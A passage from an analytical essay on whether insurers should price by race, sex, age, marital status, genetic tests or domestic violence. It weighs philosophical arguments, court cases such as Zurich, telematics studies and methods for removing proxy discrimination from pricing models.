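Kokott's remark about inborn qualities points to another argument for refusal, that it is unfair to charge people more for something they did not choose and cannot change. This argument would rule out pricing based on race, sex, age, a gene for a fatal disease or a history of abuse. It would still allow pricing based on smoking, although most adult smokers started as teenagers and many have tried to quit.

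Marital status is partly chosen. People decide whether to marry, but they need someone who agrees, and a widow did not choose to become single. The Consumer Federation of America reported in 2015 that several large insurers quoted a woman a higher price after her husband died, with no other change in her circumstances. A rule against unchosen features would protect the widow but not a man who prefers to stay single, so it would support only part of Lara's proposal.

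The usual objection to refusing features people did not choose is that too many prices depend on them. A tall man needs more food than a short one, and nobody expects grocers to compensate him. In car insurance, slow reflexes and poor eyesight are mostly bad luck, and even careful driving depends partly on temperament. If insurers had to ignore everything people cannot control, they would have little left to base prices on.

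One reply is that people's lack of control over a feature is a reason not to use it, but one that other considerations can outweigh. Age might be such a case, because people don't choose their age but everyone in middle age was once young. A driver who pays a surcharge when young gets it back through lower premiums in middle age, so the rule treats people much more equally over a lifetime than it seems to in any one year. A man who pays a surcharge for being male can't expect the same relief later.

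The control argument also fails to protect some features that most people think insurers should not use. People can leave a religion, but few would accept a surcharge on Catholics on the ground that they could convert. The surcharge would penalize a commitment that people should be free to keep. Defenders of the control argument can add a separate rule for choices that society should not discourage, which might include whether to marry. But that rule does not rest on lack of control, so the case against pricing by marital status would then depend on how much society should care about the freedom to make that choice.

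### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman's argument about domestic violence starts from what happened to the women rather than from what they could control. Someone wronged them, and the wrong raised their risk of injury. When an insurer refuses them cover because of that risk, the original wrong harms them further. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Hellman sets out a general duty under which people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse by treating it, or its effects, as grounds for imposing a new disadvantage on its victims.

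This duty explains why Prudential was wrong to cut benefits for Black customers in 1881, even if its mortality figures were correct. The company used the effects of slavery and its aftermath as a reason to pay their families less. The duty also explains why pricing by race is worse than pricing by, say, a harmless inherited tendency to drive slowly. People choose neither trait, but only race is linked to claims through a history of injustice.

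Hellman's duty has more mixed implications for sex. Women's longer life expectancy isn't the result of a wrong done to them, so the duty gives no clear reason to object to the tables in *Manhart* and *Norris*. Women in Los Angeles may have earned less because of discrimination, and higher pension contributions left them worse off still. But the department charged them more because of their life expectancy, not their low pay. The duty would apply more directly to a lender that charged women more because their employers had underpaid them.

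Marital status raised a similar problem for same-sex couples, who could not marry in some American states until 2015. An insurer that charged them a single person's rate made them pay more because they were barred from marrying. In 2026, the duty gives much less support to banning the use of marital status on behalf of single people in general, since nobody has kept them from marrying.

The duty could apply very widely, since some injustice lies behind a great many risks. Tobacco companies marketed menthol cigarettes heavily to Black Americans, and poor families often live where the roads are more dangerous. An insurer could never finish tracing every claim back to its causes. Lima Rego would deal with the uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on insurers. Under her proposed test, they must first provide evidence that a statistical difference has an explanation unrelated to past discrimination,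 and then evidence that no other known factor would predict the loss better, or nearly as well with less harm to human rights. She thinks that sex fails in at least some kinds of insurance, while age might pass. One drawback is that insurers may have to abandon a feature that nobody has shown to be connected with past injustice.

Hellman answers that other reasons can outweigh the duty. A critic can still ask why insurers and their customers should pay for what an abuser did, which is Heath's argument for leaving such costs to taxes and benefits. Part of the reply depends on how much they would pay. Suppose 1 in 50 of an insurer's customers is a victim of abuse with expected claims of 1,000 a year, while the others cost it 500 each on average. If the insurer ignores abuse and sells to everyone, its average cost is 510, so the other customers each pay 2 percent more. It is difficult to refuse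 a duty that costs them so little, particularly while the victims have no other source of help. Ignoring sex costs more in the invented car market, where women would pay about 17 percent more in total if the insurer priced by occupation alone.

### Demeaning messages

Hellman defended a different ground in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), arguing that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, or treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its social context. A head teacher who seats pupils by surname does nothing wrong, but one who seats Black pupils on one side of the hall and white pupils on the other demeans the Black pupils, because such separation has historically marked Black people as inferior. Neither the teacher's intentions nor the pupils' feelings settle whether the seating is demeaning.

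Pricing life insurance by race demeans people in this sense, especially in a country where companies defended the practice with theories of racial decline. Under Hellman's test, charging men more for car insurance does not demean them. Few people take it to mean that men are worth less, and men as a group have not had the inferior status that would give it that meaning. Blackmun made a similar point about women's pensions when he called life expectancy "nonstigmatizing". Marshall would not let employers distinguish between race-based and sex-based tables, but anyone who objects to a practice because it demeans people has to distinguish them.

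Age and smoking usually pass this test too. A higher premium may upset an 80-year-old driver, but it need not suggest that old people matter less. Whether refusing to insure victims of domestic violence passes depends on how people understand the refusal. If an insurer treats living with a violent husband as a risk the woman has chosen, like skydiving, it repeats an old habit of blaming women for the violence against them. If it treats the abuse like any other danger to her health, the message is less clear.

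That uncertainty is the main weakness of the argument. Reasonable people disagree about what a surcharge means, and a pricing model may combine a hundred features, so that no customer learns which one raised the premium. It seems odd to call a price insulting when nobody can interpret it. Hellman can reply that an act can be demeaning even if its victim never finds out, as when a landlord secretly throws away applications from Black tenants. The reply works for the landlord because we know what the landlord did and why. When an insurer lets a model choose the weights, people have less to interpret, and the financial harm to the customer may be a better reason for concern than any demeaning message.

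### Predictions that help to cause what they predict

A prediction can also be accurate because people have acted on it. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed how in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), a model of an employer who cannot see directly whether applicants have trained for a job. The employer sees only a noisy signal, such as a test result, and combines it with a belief about the applicant's group. Workers decide whether to train by comparing the cost with what training adds to their chance of getting the job:

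share who train = share whose training cost is below (value of the job) × (chance of the job if trained − chance if untrained)

An employer's belief about how many people in a group have trained affects their chances of getting a better job, both with and without training. Those chances influence how many people train, which then confirms or corrects the belief. Coate and Loury proved that more than one belief can be self-confirming, so two groups with identical abilities can end up with different levels of training.

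An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that applicants are either Green or Blue and that the job is worth 10,000 to a worker. In both groups, training costs 3,000 for 30 out of every 100 people, 6,000 for 50 and 12,000 for 20. On the employer's test, trained workers clearly pass 40 percent of the time, untrained workers fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. The employer loses three times as much on an untrained hire as it gains on a trained one, so it accepts an unclear result only if the applicant is at least 75 percent likely to have trained.

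| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Employer expects to have trained | 80 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 56% |
| Does the employer hire on an unclear result? | Yes | No |
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth to the worker | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Workers who train | 80 in 100 | 30 in 100 |

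The employer's beliefs are correct for both groups. But if the employer had expected 80 in 100 Blues to train, 80 would have done so.

Forbidding the employer to use group membership can help or harm, depending on what share of the applicants are Blue. If half are Blue, the employer expects 55 in 100 applicants to have trained. The chance that someone with an unclear result has trained is then 79 percent, so the employer hires on unclear results, and the Blues have as much reason to train as the Greens. If three quarters are Blue, that chance is only 69 percent. The employer then refuses everyone with an unclear result, and training among the Greens also falls to 30 in 100. Coate and Loury similarly warned that an employer who lowers the standard for one group to fill a hiring quota can weaken that group's reason to train.

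The argument that using a feature can preserve the difference it predicts applies less often to insurance than to hiring. A smaller pension doesn't make women live longer, and a higher premium doesn't make anyone age faster. Few single people will drive worse because they pay more. A surcharge on smokers gives them a reason to quit, so if it has any effect, it makes the prediction less true. Race is harder to judge, because refusing cover to Black families could leave them poorer and less healthy, which would help preserve the difference in death rates. The size of that effect is an empirical question.

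Domestic violence is the clearest case in insurance. If an insurer searches medical records for signs of abuse, a woman has a reason to hide her injuries from a doctor. If her only health cover comes through her husband's job, and other insurers refuse her, leaving him becomes more expensive. Both effects make further injury more likely, so refusing to cover abused women helps cause the losses insurers cite to justify the refusal.

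### Where the grounds disagree

Applied to the six features, the five grounds give these answers:

| Feature | Individual treatment (Eidelson) | Lack of control | Compounding injustice | Demeaning message | Self-fulfilling prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Not on its own | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Possibly exclude |
| Sex | Not on its own | Exclude | Mostly allow | Depends on context | Exclude in some hiring, allow in pensions |
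| Age | Not on its own | Exclude, unless costs even out over a lifetime | Mostly allow | Mostly allow | Allow |
| Smoking | Allow | Mostly allow | Mostly allow | Allow | Allow |
| Marital status | Not on its own | Exclude for some people | Mostly allow | Mostly allow | Allow |
| Domestic violence | Not on its own | Exclude | Exclude | Often exclude | Exclude |

Using race or having been a victim of domestic violence as a feature attracts the broadest opposition, but only race is on most lists of protected features. The nine features in Britain's *Equality Act 2010* do not include having been the victim of a crime. Legislators have mostly drawn up such lists from broad categories that have caused trouble in many areas of life, so they can easily miss a feature that matters in only one kind of decision.

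The disagreement is sharpest over sex. Someone who objects to charging people for features they didn't choose should support the outcome of *Test-Achats* and want American insurers to follow the same rule. Someone who objects only to prices that demean people or compound injustice could let insurers charge men more for car insurance and still oppose actuarial tables based on race. Marshall's argument that sex and race must be treated alike is sound as a reading of Title VII, but these last two objections give no reason to extend it to all insurance.

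Lara's proposal has the weakest support of the current bans. None of the grounds justifies excluding marital status for everyone. Under Eidelson's version of individual treatment, insurers need only give a driver's record enough weight, which Proposition 103 already requires. The most promising defence is that the state should not make single people pay for how they live, but this depends on a view about marriage and privacy that Lara did not argue for in his statement.

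Better prediction would remove some of these objections but not others. The averages in *Manhart* were accurate for women as a group, but Stevens objected because they were wrong about many individual women. If an insurer could foresee exactly when each customer would die, nobody would be paying for a generalisation that did not fit them, so Stevens's objection would disappear, as would Schauer's worry about overuse. Eidelson's objection would remain where the insurer predicts choices, because a driver might still object to an insurer that treats a future decision to speed as already made.

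An insurer with perfect foresight would have no need to mention race or sex, so the objection to demeaning messages would lose much of its force. But Black customers might still pay more on average if they died younger, and Hellman's duty not to compound injustice would apply as strongly as before. The objection from lack of control would also be as strong, because a woman who is certain to develop a fatal genetic disease has no more control over it than one who merely might. With no uncertainty left to insure against, she could get help only through taxes or a rule that makes other customers pay.

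Showing that a prediction is accurate doesn't answer the worry that it is self-fulfilling. The employer in the invented labour market expects 30 in 100 Blues to have trained, and every year 30 in 100 have. Checking the forecast against the results would never reveal that the same workers would have trained at the Greens' rate if the employer had expected them to.

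## The case for allowing a protected feature only when it is justified

Many legislatures let insurers use a protected feature if they can justify it, a compromise between allowing every predictive feature and banning some outright. The wording of these laws varies, but a full justification has three parts: the insurer must have sound data showing that the feature predicts claims, the price difference must be proportionate to the difference in risk, and there must be no less discriminatory way to set the price.

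In the invented car market, the insurer could easily meet the first condition, since men cost it 200 more than women in the same job. The second condition would limit the surcharge on men to 200. An insurer that charged builders 100 extra and then added the full 260 gap between the average man and the average woman would be charging men twice for the effect of their jobs. The third condition, which has caused the most disagreement, depends on what else the insurer could learn about its customers.

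### *Zurich*: a young man's car premium

In 1983 Michael Bates, a young single man in Ontario, complained that Zurich Insurance charged him more for car insurance than it charged drivers over 25 or a young single woman with the same driving record. Ontario's Human Rights Code banned discrimination by age, sex and marital status, but let insurers use those features on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". A board of inquiry upheld the complaint because Zurich had not shown that giving up the features would undermine the essence of its business. Two Ontario courts sided with Zurich, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada did too, by five votes to two, in *Ontario Human Rights Commission v. Zurich Insurance Company*.

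Nobody disputed that Zurich had acted in good faith, so the case depended on what counts as reasonable. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Case summaries*, Justice John Sopinka's majority opinion required the insurer to be following a sound and accepted insurance practice and to have no practical alternative. Zurich met the first requirement because young men had more accidents, and more serious ones, than other drivers. Sopinka held that this correlation was not enough by itself, since allowing discrimination based only on averages would perpetuate stereotypes.

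Zurich passed the second part because nobody in 1983 had the statistics to price young drivers' insurance any other way, and the majority would not make an insurer guess at its premiums. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human rights issues in insurance* adds that the judges had evidence that useful statistics take three years to collect. The judges also warned that "the industry must strive to avoid setting premiums based on enumerated grounds", meaning the features listed in the code.

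Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé, dissenting, wanted proof that age, sex and marital status cause accidents. Insurers had never isolated the effect of these features from other differences between drivers, she wrote, and had relied on myth and stereotype instead. She also thought an alternative already existed, because Zurich priced drivers over 25 by their accident records and the distance they drove. Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted the majority's test but thought Zurich had failed it. The company could not show that it lacked an alternative, because it had never collected the data to settle the question.

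McLachlin has the stronger argument about incentives. Under the majority's approach, an insurer that records nothing about how far young people drive can keep saying that it has no other way to set their premiums. The majority's warning limits this defence only if a later court enforces it.

Experience elsewhere also suggested that alternatives were possible. The Ontario Human Rights Commission noted that Massachusetts priced car insurance by driving record and a points system, ignoring age, sex and marital status except for a discount for drivers over 65. But Massachusetts imposed its rules on every insurer. An insurer that stops pricing by sex while its rivals continue can lose both customers and money. In the invented market, it would charge all builders 610. The female builders would leave for a rival charging them 450, and the insurer would lose 40 on each male builder who stayed. An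 alternative that is practical when the whole market adopts it can therefore ruin a company that adopts it alone, which is a reason for regulators rather than courts to decide when a feature must be dropped.

### Exceptions for disability and age

Some other laws have similar but less strict exceptions, which do not expressly require the insurer to look for an alternative. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has one for disability and another for age. The Anti-Discrimination Act 1977 in New South Wales, an Australian state, has one for disability.

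| Law | Features | Evidence the insurer needs | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, as read in *Zurich* | Age, sex, marital status, family status, disability | Statistics that support a sound and accepted practice | No practical alternative |
| New South Wales | Disability | Actuarial or statistical data that it is reasonable to rely on | Terms are reasonable given the data and other relevant factors |
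| Britain | Disability | Relevant information from a reliable source | Acting on the information is reasonable |
| Britain | Age | Relevant information from a reliable source | None |

Under the British rule on disability, a travel insurer could charge a man with epilepsy more if medical studies showed that people with his condition claim more often. Refusing him cover might still be unreasonable if he had gone ten years without a seizure. To charge more for age, the insurer needs only relevant information about the risk. Surcharges for age can even out over a lifetime, but most people with a lifelong disability never get the lower price.

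A Canadian case about disability shows how much depends on the evidence. In 1987, a mental disorder left Betty-Lu Gibbs, an employee of a Saskatchewan cooperative, unable to work. Her employer's insurance replaced lost income until age 65 for physical disabilities, but stopped after two years for mental ones unless the employee was in an institution. The Supreme Court of Canada found this discriminatory in 1996. The judges distinguished the case from *Zurich*, where the insurer had brought evidence that it could not set prices using other data. The limit on Gibbs's benefits seemed to come from a stereotype about people with mental disabilities.

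Gary Thornton, who was HIV-positive, lost a similar claim. His employer's plan excluded illnesses for which a worker had seen a doctor in the 90 days before cover began, and Thornton had seen his doctor twice about his HIV status. The Ontario board that heard the case accepted that insurers need such clauses, and so can justify them, for groups of fewer than 100 employees, where one expensive claim has a large effect, but not for larger groups.

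### Genetic tests in life insurance

The result of a genetic test for Huntington's disease would be justified under almost any version of this rule. The gene causes the disease, doctors know roughly how it shortens life, and no other information predicts the disease as well in someone who is still healthy. Legislators who stop insurers from using the result need a reason other than that it predicts poorly.

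In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts employers and health insurers. Anderson, Lewis and Prince explain in a survey of all fifty states that it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, though several states regulate those policies themselves. Since July 2020, for example, Florida has barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set premiums, unless the person has a diagnosis.

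Canada has a stricter national rule. Its Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 made it a crime to demand a genetic test, or the results of an earlier one, as a condition of a contract, or to use someone's results without written consent. Insurers can still ask about a family history of disease.

Australia's ban on life insurers' use of genetic test results took effect on October 8, 2026. Since 2019, life insurers had followed a voluntary moratorium that let them ask for test results only for large policies, such as death cover above A$500,000. A 2023 Monash University report found that the moratorium did not adequately prevent discrimination. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), the new law makes it an offence for a life insurer to seek or use a person's genetic test results when deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. The insurer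 also may not ask whether someone has taken a test, or request a full medical file that might contain the result. It may still use a clinical diagnosis, including one that a genetic test helped to establish.

The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) defended the ban on public health grounds, arguing that genetic testing saves lives and that fear of losing insurance should not put people off it. Like the objection to searching medical records for signs of abuse, this one applies however accurate the information is. Australia's Disability Discrimination Act has an exception for reasonable use of actuarial data, but under the new law, using genetic information against someone in life insurance is never reasonable.

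People can still volunteer a good result if they consent in writing and the insurer does not use it against them. This exception could weaken the ban. A child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene, and the insurer may ask about the parent's diagnosis. Suppose 100 people have an affected parent, and 20 of the 50 without the gene send in a negative test. Of the 80 who say nothing, 50 have the gene, or 62.5 percent. An insurer could in principle cite that figure to charge those 80 more without seeing a positive test.

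The ban covers only genetic information in life insurance. Disability Insider (2026) reported that Rosemary Kayess, Australia's Disability Discrimination Commissioner, welcomed the ban but said a broader review of insurance practices was still needed.

### How American states differ

Avraham and colleagues compiled the insurance discrimination laws of all fifty states and Washington, D.C., as of 2014. Their survey covered nine features and five kinds of insurance (health, life, disability, car, and property and casualty, which includes home insurance). More than half of the jurisdictions had no ban on using race in life, health or disability insurance. The researchers had expected every jurisdiction to ban the use of race, national origin and religion in all five kinds.

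| Feature and type of insurance | Jurisdictions with a ban, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Race, property and casualty | 34 |
| Race, car | 28 |
| Sexual orientation, health | 15 |
| Sex, car | 9 |
| Age, car | 9 |
| Genetic tests, disability | 6 |
| Location or zip code, property and casualty | 2 |

Some of these counts are out of date. California, for example, has not allowed car insurers to use sex since 2019. The lack of a ban also does not show that insurers use the feature, and federal law stops health insurers from pricing by sex even where a state would allow it. Where a state has no specific rule, its general ban on "unfair discrimination" still applies, so many states in effect impose the first two conditions of the middle position but not the third.

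In the later article *Towards A Universal Framework For Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz argued that three factors explain much of the variation: how well the feature predicts losses, how much adverse selection a restriction would cause, and how far people regard using the feature as illicit. The list leaves out whether the insurer has a less discriminatory alternative, a notable omission because a restriction costs an insurer much less if something else predicts claims just as well.

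### Distance driven as an alternative to sex

Car insurers can now use telematics devices, which record how a customer drives, usually by GPS. Zurich did not have this alternative in 1983. Suppose that in the invented market every 1,000 kilometres adds 20 to a driver's expected claims, and that men drive 10,000 kilometres a year more than women in the same job. Distance explains the whole difference of 200 between the sexes. Under sex-based pricing, a man who drives as little as the average woman in his job pays 200 too much. An insurer that reads his odometer no longer needs to know his sex.

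In *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016) examined whether real drivers resemble this example. They studied 8,198 customers of a large Spanish insurer, all under 30, who took out a telematics policy in 2009. GPS devices recorded each customer's distance, speeding, night driving and city driving until the end of 2011. The men drove an average of 34 kilometres a day and the women 28. The men also did more of their driving at night and above the speed limit.

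The study used a survival model, which estimates how long it takes until an event happens, and can include people to whom it has not yet happened. Here the event was a driver's first accident at fault. The model has the form

ln(T) = Xβ + σw,

where T is the time to that accident, X contains facts about the driver and the driving, β contains their weights, and σw is random variation. A negative weight means an earlier accident.

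The first version of the model included speeding, night driving, city driving, experience and the age of the car, but not distance. Being male had a weight of −0.118 (p = 0.024), so men had their first accident after about 11 percent less time than otherwise similar women. When the researchers added kilometres per day, the weight for being male changed to 0.017 (p = 0.74), statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weight on distance was −0.0231 per daily kilometre. The men's extra six kilometres a day would shorten the time to a first accident by about 13 percent, enough to account for the original gap.

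The researchers concluded that driving data can replace sex in pricing. The evidence is good but leaves room for a smaller effect. Given the standard error of 0.051, the results are compatible with men having their first accident anywhere from 8 percent sooner to 12 percent later than women who drive as far. Ayuso and colleagues also fitted separate models for men and women and estimated the chance of an accident in the first year for typical driving patterns:

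| Risk group | Share of all drivers | Chance for men | Chance for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Medium | 1% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| High | 19% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| Too risky for a discount | 80% | 28.7% | 25.5% |

The estimates for men and women are almost equal in the first three groups, but the men's is three percentage points higher in the last group, which contained four in five drivers. In the separate models for each sex, speeding predicted accidents only for men and night driving only for women. Ayuso and colleagues likewise found in a companion paper that driving patterns affect the accident risk of men and women differently. If so, a model that uses the same weights for everyone will misprice insurance for some drivers even when the insurer knows how they drive.

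The study also measured when accidents happened, not what they cost. An insurer needs both figures, and the evidence in *Zurich* was that young men's accidents were more serious as well as more frequent. These drivers had chosen a telematics policy, so they may differ from other young people. However, a later study by Roel Verbelen, Katrien Antonio and Gerda Claeskens (2018) points in the same direction. It found that, among young Belgian drivers with telematics policies, the recordings made sex redundant for predicting how often they claimed.

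### The privacy cost

A man who wants car insurance that isn't priced by sex may have to let the insurer track his car by GPS. Regular stops at a mosque, a cancer clinic or a gay bar can indicate his religion, health or sexual orientation, so a device that makes one protected feature unnecessary can reveal several others.

Drivers may not know that someone is recording them. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations, as often as every three seconds, and selling the data without proper consent. Some of the data went to companies that compile reports for insurers.

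Consent solves only part of the problem. If an insurer offers telematics as an option and prices everyone else by sex, a careful young man has to either give up some privacy or pay a surcharge, which wealthier men can more easily afford.

A less intrusive device might be enough. In the Spanish data, the weight for being male lost its significance only when the model included distance, which an odometer can record without tracking location. Ayuso and colleagues point out that odometer readings are open to fraud, and they did not test whether distance would be enough without the data on speed and night driving. But the search for a less discriminatory alternative should include the least intrusive one, and an annual reading by a garage would give the insurer very little information about where its customers go.

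### The worry that any correlation will do

The main objection to allowing a protected feature when the insurer can justify it is that insurers will nearly always find a justification. An insurer that tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about 50 to appear to predict claims. Insurers also hold most of the data and employ most of the people who can analyse it. The Ontario Human Rights Commission complained that the court in *Zurich* deferred to the industry's established practice, which is not a defence in other discrimination cases.

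Under the requirement of sound data, a regulator can insist that the insurer check a correlation against new customers, which usually eliminates those that arose by chance. The check doesn't remove correlations that are real but have nothing obvious to do with driving. In 1997 an Ontario insurer proposed to price car insurance partly by whether customers owned a credit card, had been bankrupt, or had a steady job and home. The provincial insurance regulator called a hearing instead of approving the plan. It argued that customers should be able to see how their driving affects their rate, and the insurer withdrew before the hearing began.

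The regulator's position resembles L'Heureux-Dubé's demand for a causal link. The Spanish results give her dissent some support, because much of what looked like an effect of sex was an effect of distance. But causation is hard to prove without experiments, and insurers cannot randomly assign people to be young or male. Requiring such proof would also exclude features that most people accept, such as a past accident, which predicts later ones mainly because it is a sign of how someone drives. Requiring insurers to look for a better predictor achieves much of the same purpose with less proof, because if something like distance is the real cause, measuring it should make the protected feature unnecessary.

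But even a strict version of the test can permit what many people would refuse. When Prudential cut benefits for Black customers in 1881, its figures on death rates may have been accurate, and it had little data on housing or medical care to use instead. If the cut was in proportion to the difference in death rates, the company could have met all three conditions. Ontario's exception for insurers avoids this result because it does not mention race, so no statistics can justify using race. Before any insurer produced its data, the legislators had to decide which features insurers may try to justify, and that decision required one of the arguments for refusing a feature whatever it predicts.

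## How a removed feature returns through proxies, and the case for using it to stop them

When lawmakers ban the use of a feature such as sex, an insurer can comply by deleting it from its data. Two customers who differ only in sex then pay the same price. But other facts in a customer's file, such as occupation, are correlated with sex, and a model fitted to past claims gives them part of the weight that sex would have had, an effect called proxy leakage. Some economists and actuaries have therefore concluded that an insurer barred from pricing by sex should include sex in its model.

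### What builders pay when the insurer deletes sex

In the invented car market, expected claims are 350 for a woman who works in an office. Being male adds 200, and being a builder adds 100. Suppose the insurer deletes sex and fits its regression again using occupation alone. Builders' claims average 610 and office workers' average 390, so occupation now gets a weight of 220, although being a builder adds only 100.

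The other 120 is the effect of sex returning through occupation. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias, and the derivation is short. Write the full relationship as

expected claims = a + b × male + c × builder,

where "male" and "builder" are each 1 or 0. The average for builders is a + b × (share of builders who are men) + c. The average for office workers is a + b × (share of office workers who are men). Subtracting one from the other gives the weight that occupation gets in a model without sex:

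c + b × (share of men among builders − share of men among office workers)
= 100 + 200 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 220

The leaked part is a product, so nothing would leak if men and women in the same job had equal expected claims, or if both jobs employed the same share of men. With many permitted features, the leak spreads across all of them. Each feature's weight shifts by b times its weight in a regression that predicts sex from the whole set.

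Under this model, a female builder pays 610, which is 160 more than her expected claims of 450, because most builders are men. A male office worker gets a discount of 160 because most office workers are women.

Leakage can also hide a real risk. If women held 400 of the 500 building jobs and 100 of the 500 office jobs, the weight on occupation would be 100 + 200 × (0.2 − 0.8), or −20. The insurer would then charge builders less than office workers, even though building work raises the expected claims of both men and women.

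### Which correlated features are proxies

A feature can correlate with race or sex without leaking either into a model's predictions. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. The surcharge would fall mainly on Black customers. But members of the group probably die younger because cancer runs in their families, so membership would stop predicting claims if the model included their genes. Adding race to the model would leave the weight on membership about the same, provided that income and access to health care explain any racial difference in death rates. Membership therefore leaks genetic risk into the price rather than race, though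 the surcharge might still count as indirect discrimination by race.

Many features predict an outcome in their own right and also act as proxies for a demographic feature. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a customer's native language with diabetes. Language may add little to a health insurer's forecast except as a sign of ethnicity. Diabetes leads to medical bills whoever has it, and is also more common in some ethnic groups. Occupation in the invented market is like diabetes. It has an effect of 100 of its own and picks up another 120 from sex, so banning it would remove both.

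One proposal is to drop a proxy only when the model predicts equally well without it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), whose title refers to the 2023 Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious college admissions, recommends this test for finding a less discriminatory way to hire. The test is a sensible way to remove unneeded features, but it does little about leakage. Once sex is removed, a proxy for it improves predictions, so the features that leak most are likely to be kept. Occupation would easily be kept in the invented market, and the female builder would still pay 610.

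### Estimating with sex, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that keeps occupation's own effect but stops it from standing in for sex. The insurer first fits the model with sex included, so that the model attributes only 100 to being a builder. It then sets prices as if every customer had the average value for sex. Half the drivers in the market are men, so "male" becomes 0.5 for everyone. A builder pays 350 + 200 × 0.5 + 100, or 550, and an office worker pays 450.

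Lindholm and colleagues, who describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as their own, gave it a general form that works with any statistical model. They start from the best-estimate price μ(X, D), the expected loss given the permitted features X and the protected feature D. The unaware price, which comes from a model fitted without D, is an average of best-estimate prices:

unaware price = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X)

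Here d runs over the values of the protected feature, and P(d | X) is the share of customers with features X who have the value d. Among builders the weights are 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, which gives 0.8 × 650 + 0.2 × 450 = 610. Among office workers the weights are reversed, and that change of weights is the leak. The remedy is to use one set of weights, written P*(d), for everybody:

discrimination-free price = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d)

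With weights of one half, a builder pays 0.5 × 650 + 0.5 × 450 = 550, and an office worker pays 0.5 × 550 + 0.5 × 350 = 450.

| Group | Drivers | Best-estimate price | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male builders | 400 | 650 | 610 | 550 |
| Female builders | 100 | 450 | 610 | 550 |
| Male office workers | 100 | 550 | 390 | 450 |
| Female office workers | 400 | 350 | 390 | 450 |

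The premiums still add up to 500,000. The insurer needs to know the sex of the past customers whose claims it used to fit the model, but it doesn't need to ask new customers for theirs.

"Discrimination-free" is the actuaries' term. Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that it matches any country's legal definition, and they leave open when an insurer should use the method.

### Results on real data

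Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from an American programme for unemployed workers. Under a 1993 law, states score people claiming unemployment benefits by how likely they are to exhaust them, and refer those at high risk to services that help them find work (Coffey Communications, *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, 2007). Civil rights law keeps age, race and sex out of the scores. The scores typically use education, past wages, industry and occupation, each of which may be a proxy for a banned feature. A worker whose score is too low because of a proxy can miss out on help.

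Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate proxy effects and still predict well compared with banning the contentious variables. In the invented market, the average squared gap between a driver's price and expected claims is 6,400 for the unaware price, 10,000 for the discrimination-free price, and 18,500 if the insurer ignores both sex and occupation and charges everyone 500. Averaging out sex therefore loses some accuracy compared with deleting it, but much less than deleting occupation too.

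In a larger application, Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied models that predict whether defendants awaiting trial in New York City will get into trouble if released. They compared commonly used algorithms with two corrected versions. One averages out race as Pope and Sydnor proposed. The other fits the model to white defendants alone and applies the resulting weights to everyone, which amounts to setting P* to 1 for white people and 0 for everyone else. Both versions substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

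Neither correction can fix false data. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a Black defendant's record exaggerates his past offending, and that record still counts against him after the model averages out race. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho tried Pope and Sydnor's technique on models for restaurant inspections and, according to Prince and Schwarcz, cautioned that it may not suit disparities that come from bias.

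### Who gains from the correction

When the insurer moves from the unaware price to the discrimination-free one, a female builder pays 60 less, but four times as many women work in offices, and each of them pays 60 more. Women's total premiums rise from 217,000 to 235,000, against expected claims of 185,000. Under the unaware price, leakage had lowered women's premiums to reflect part of their lower risk, and the discrimination-free price removes that reduction.

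The effect reverses when the protected group has higher claims. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented example from health insurance in which women claim more than men and are also more likely to smoke.

| Group | Claims | Years of cover | Claims per year of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | 32 | 133 | 0.241 |
| Men who smoke | 4 | 24 | 0.167 |
| Women who don't smoke | 28 | 131 | 0.214 |
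| Men who don't smoke | 48 | 301 | 0.159 |

An insurer that removes sex from its data finds that smokers average 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers 0.176. If it instead includes sex in the model and then averages it out, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so most of the apparent effect of smoking was the effect of sex. Women's share of the total cost is 53.6 percent when prices use sex, 47.8 percent when sex is removed and 45.7 percent when it is averaged out.

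The correction therefore helps whichever group has the higher expected claims. Someone who wants to protect Black customers from a surcharge that reflects past injustice has a good reason to support it. In car insurance, it completes a transfer from women to men, which appeals only to people who think men should not pay more because they are men. The mathematics would be the same if the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped, and Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes no account of history.

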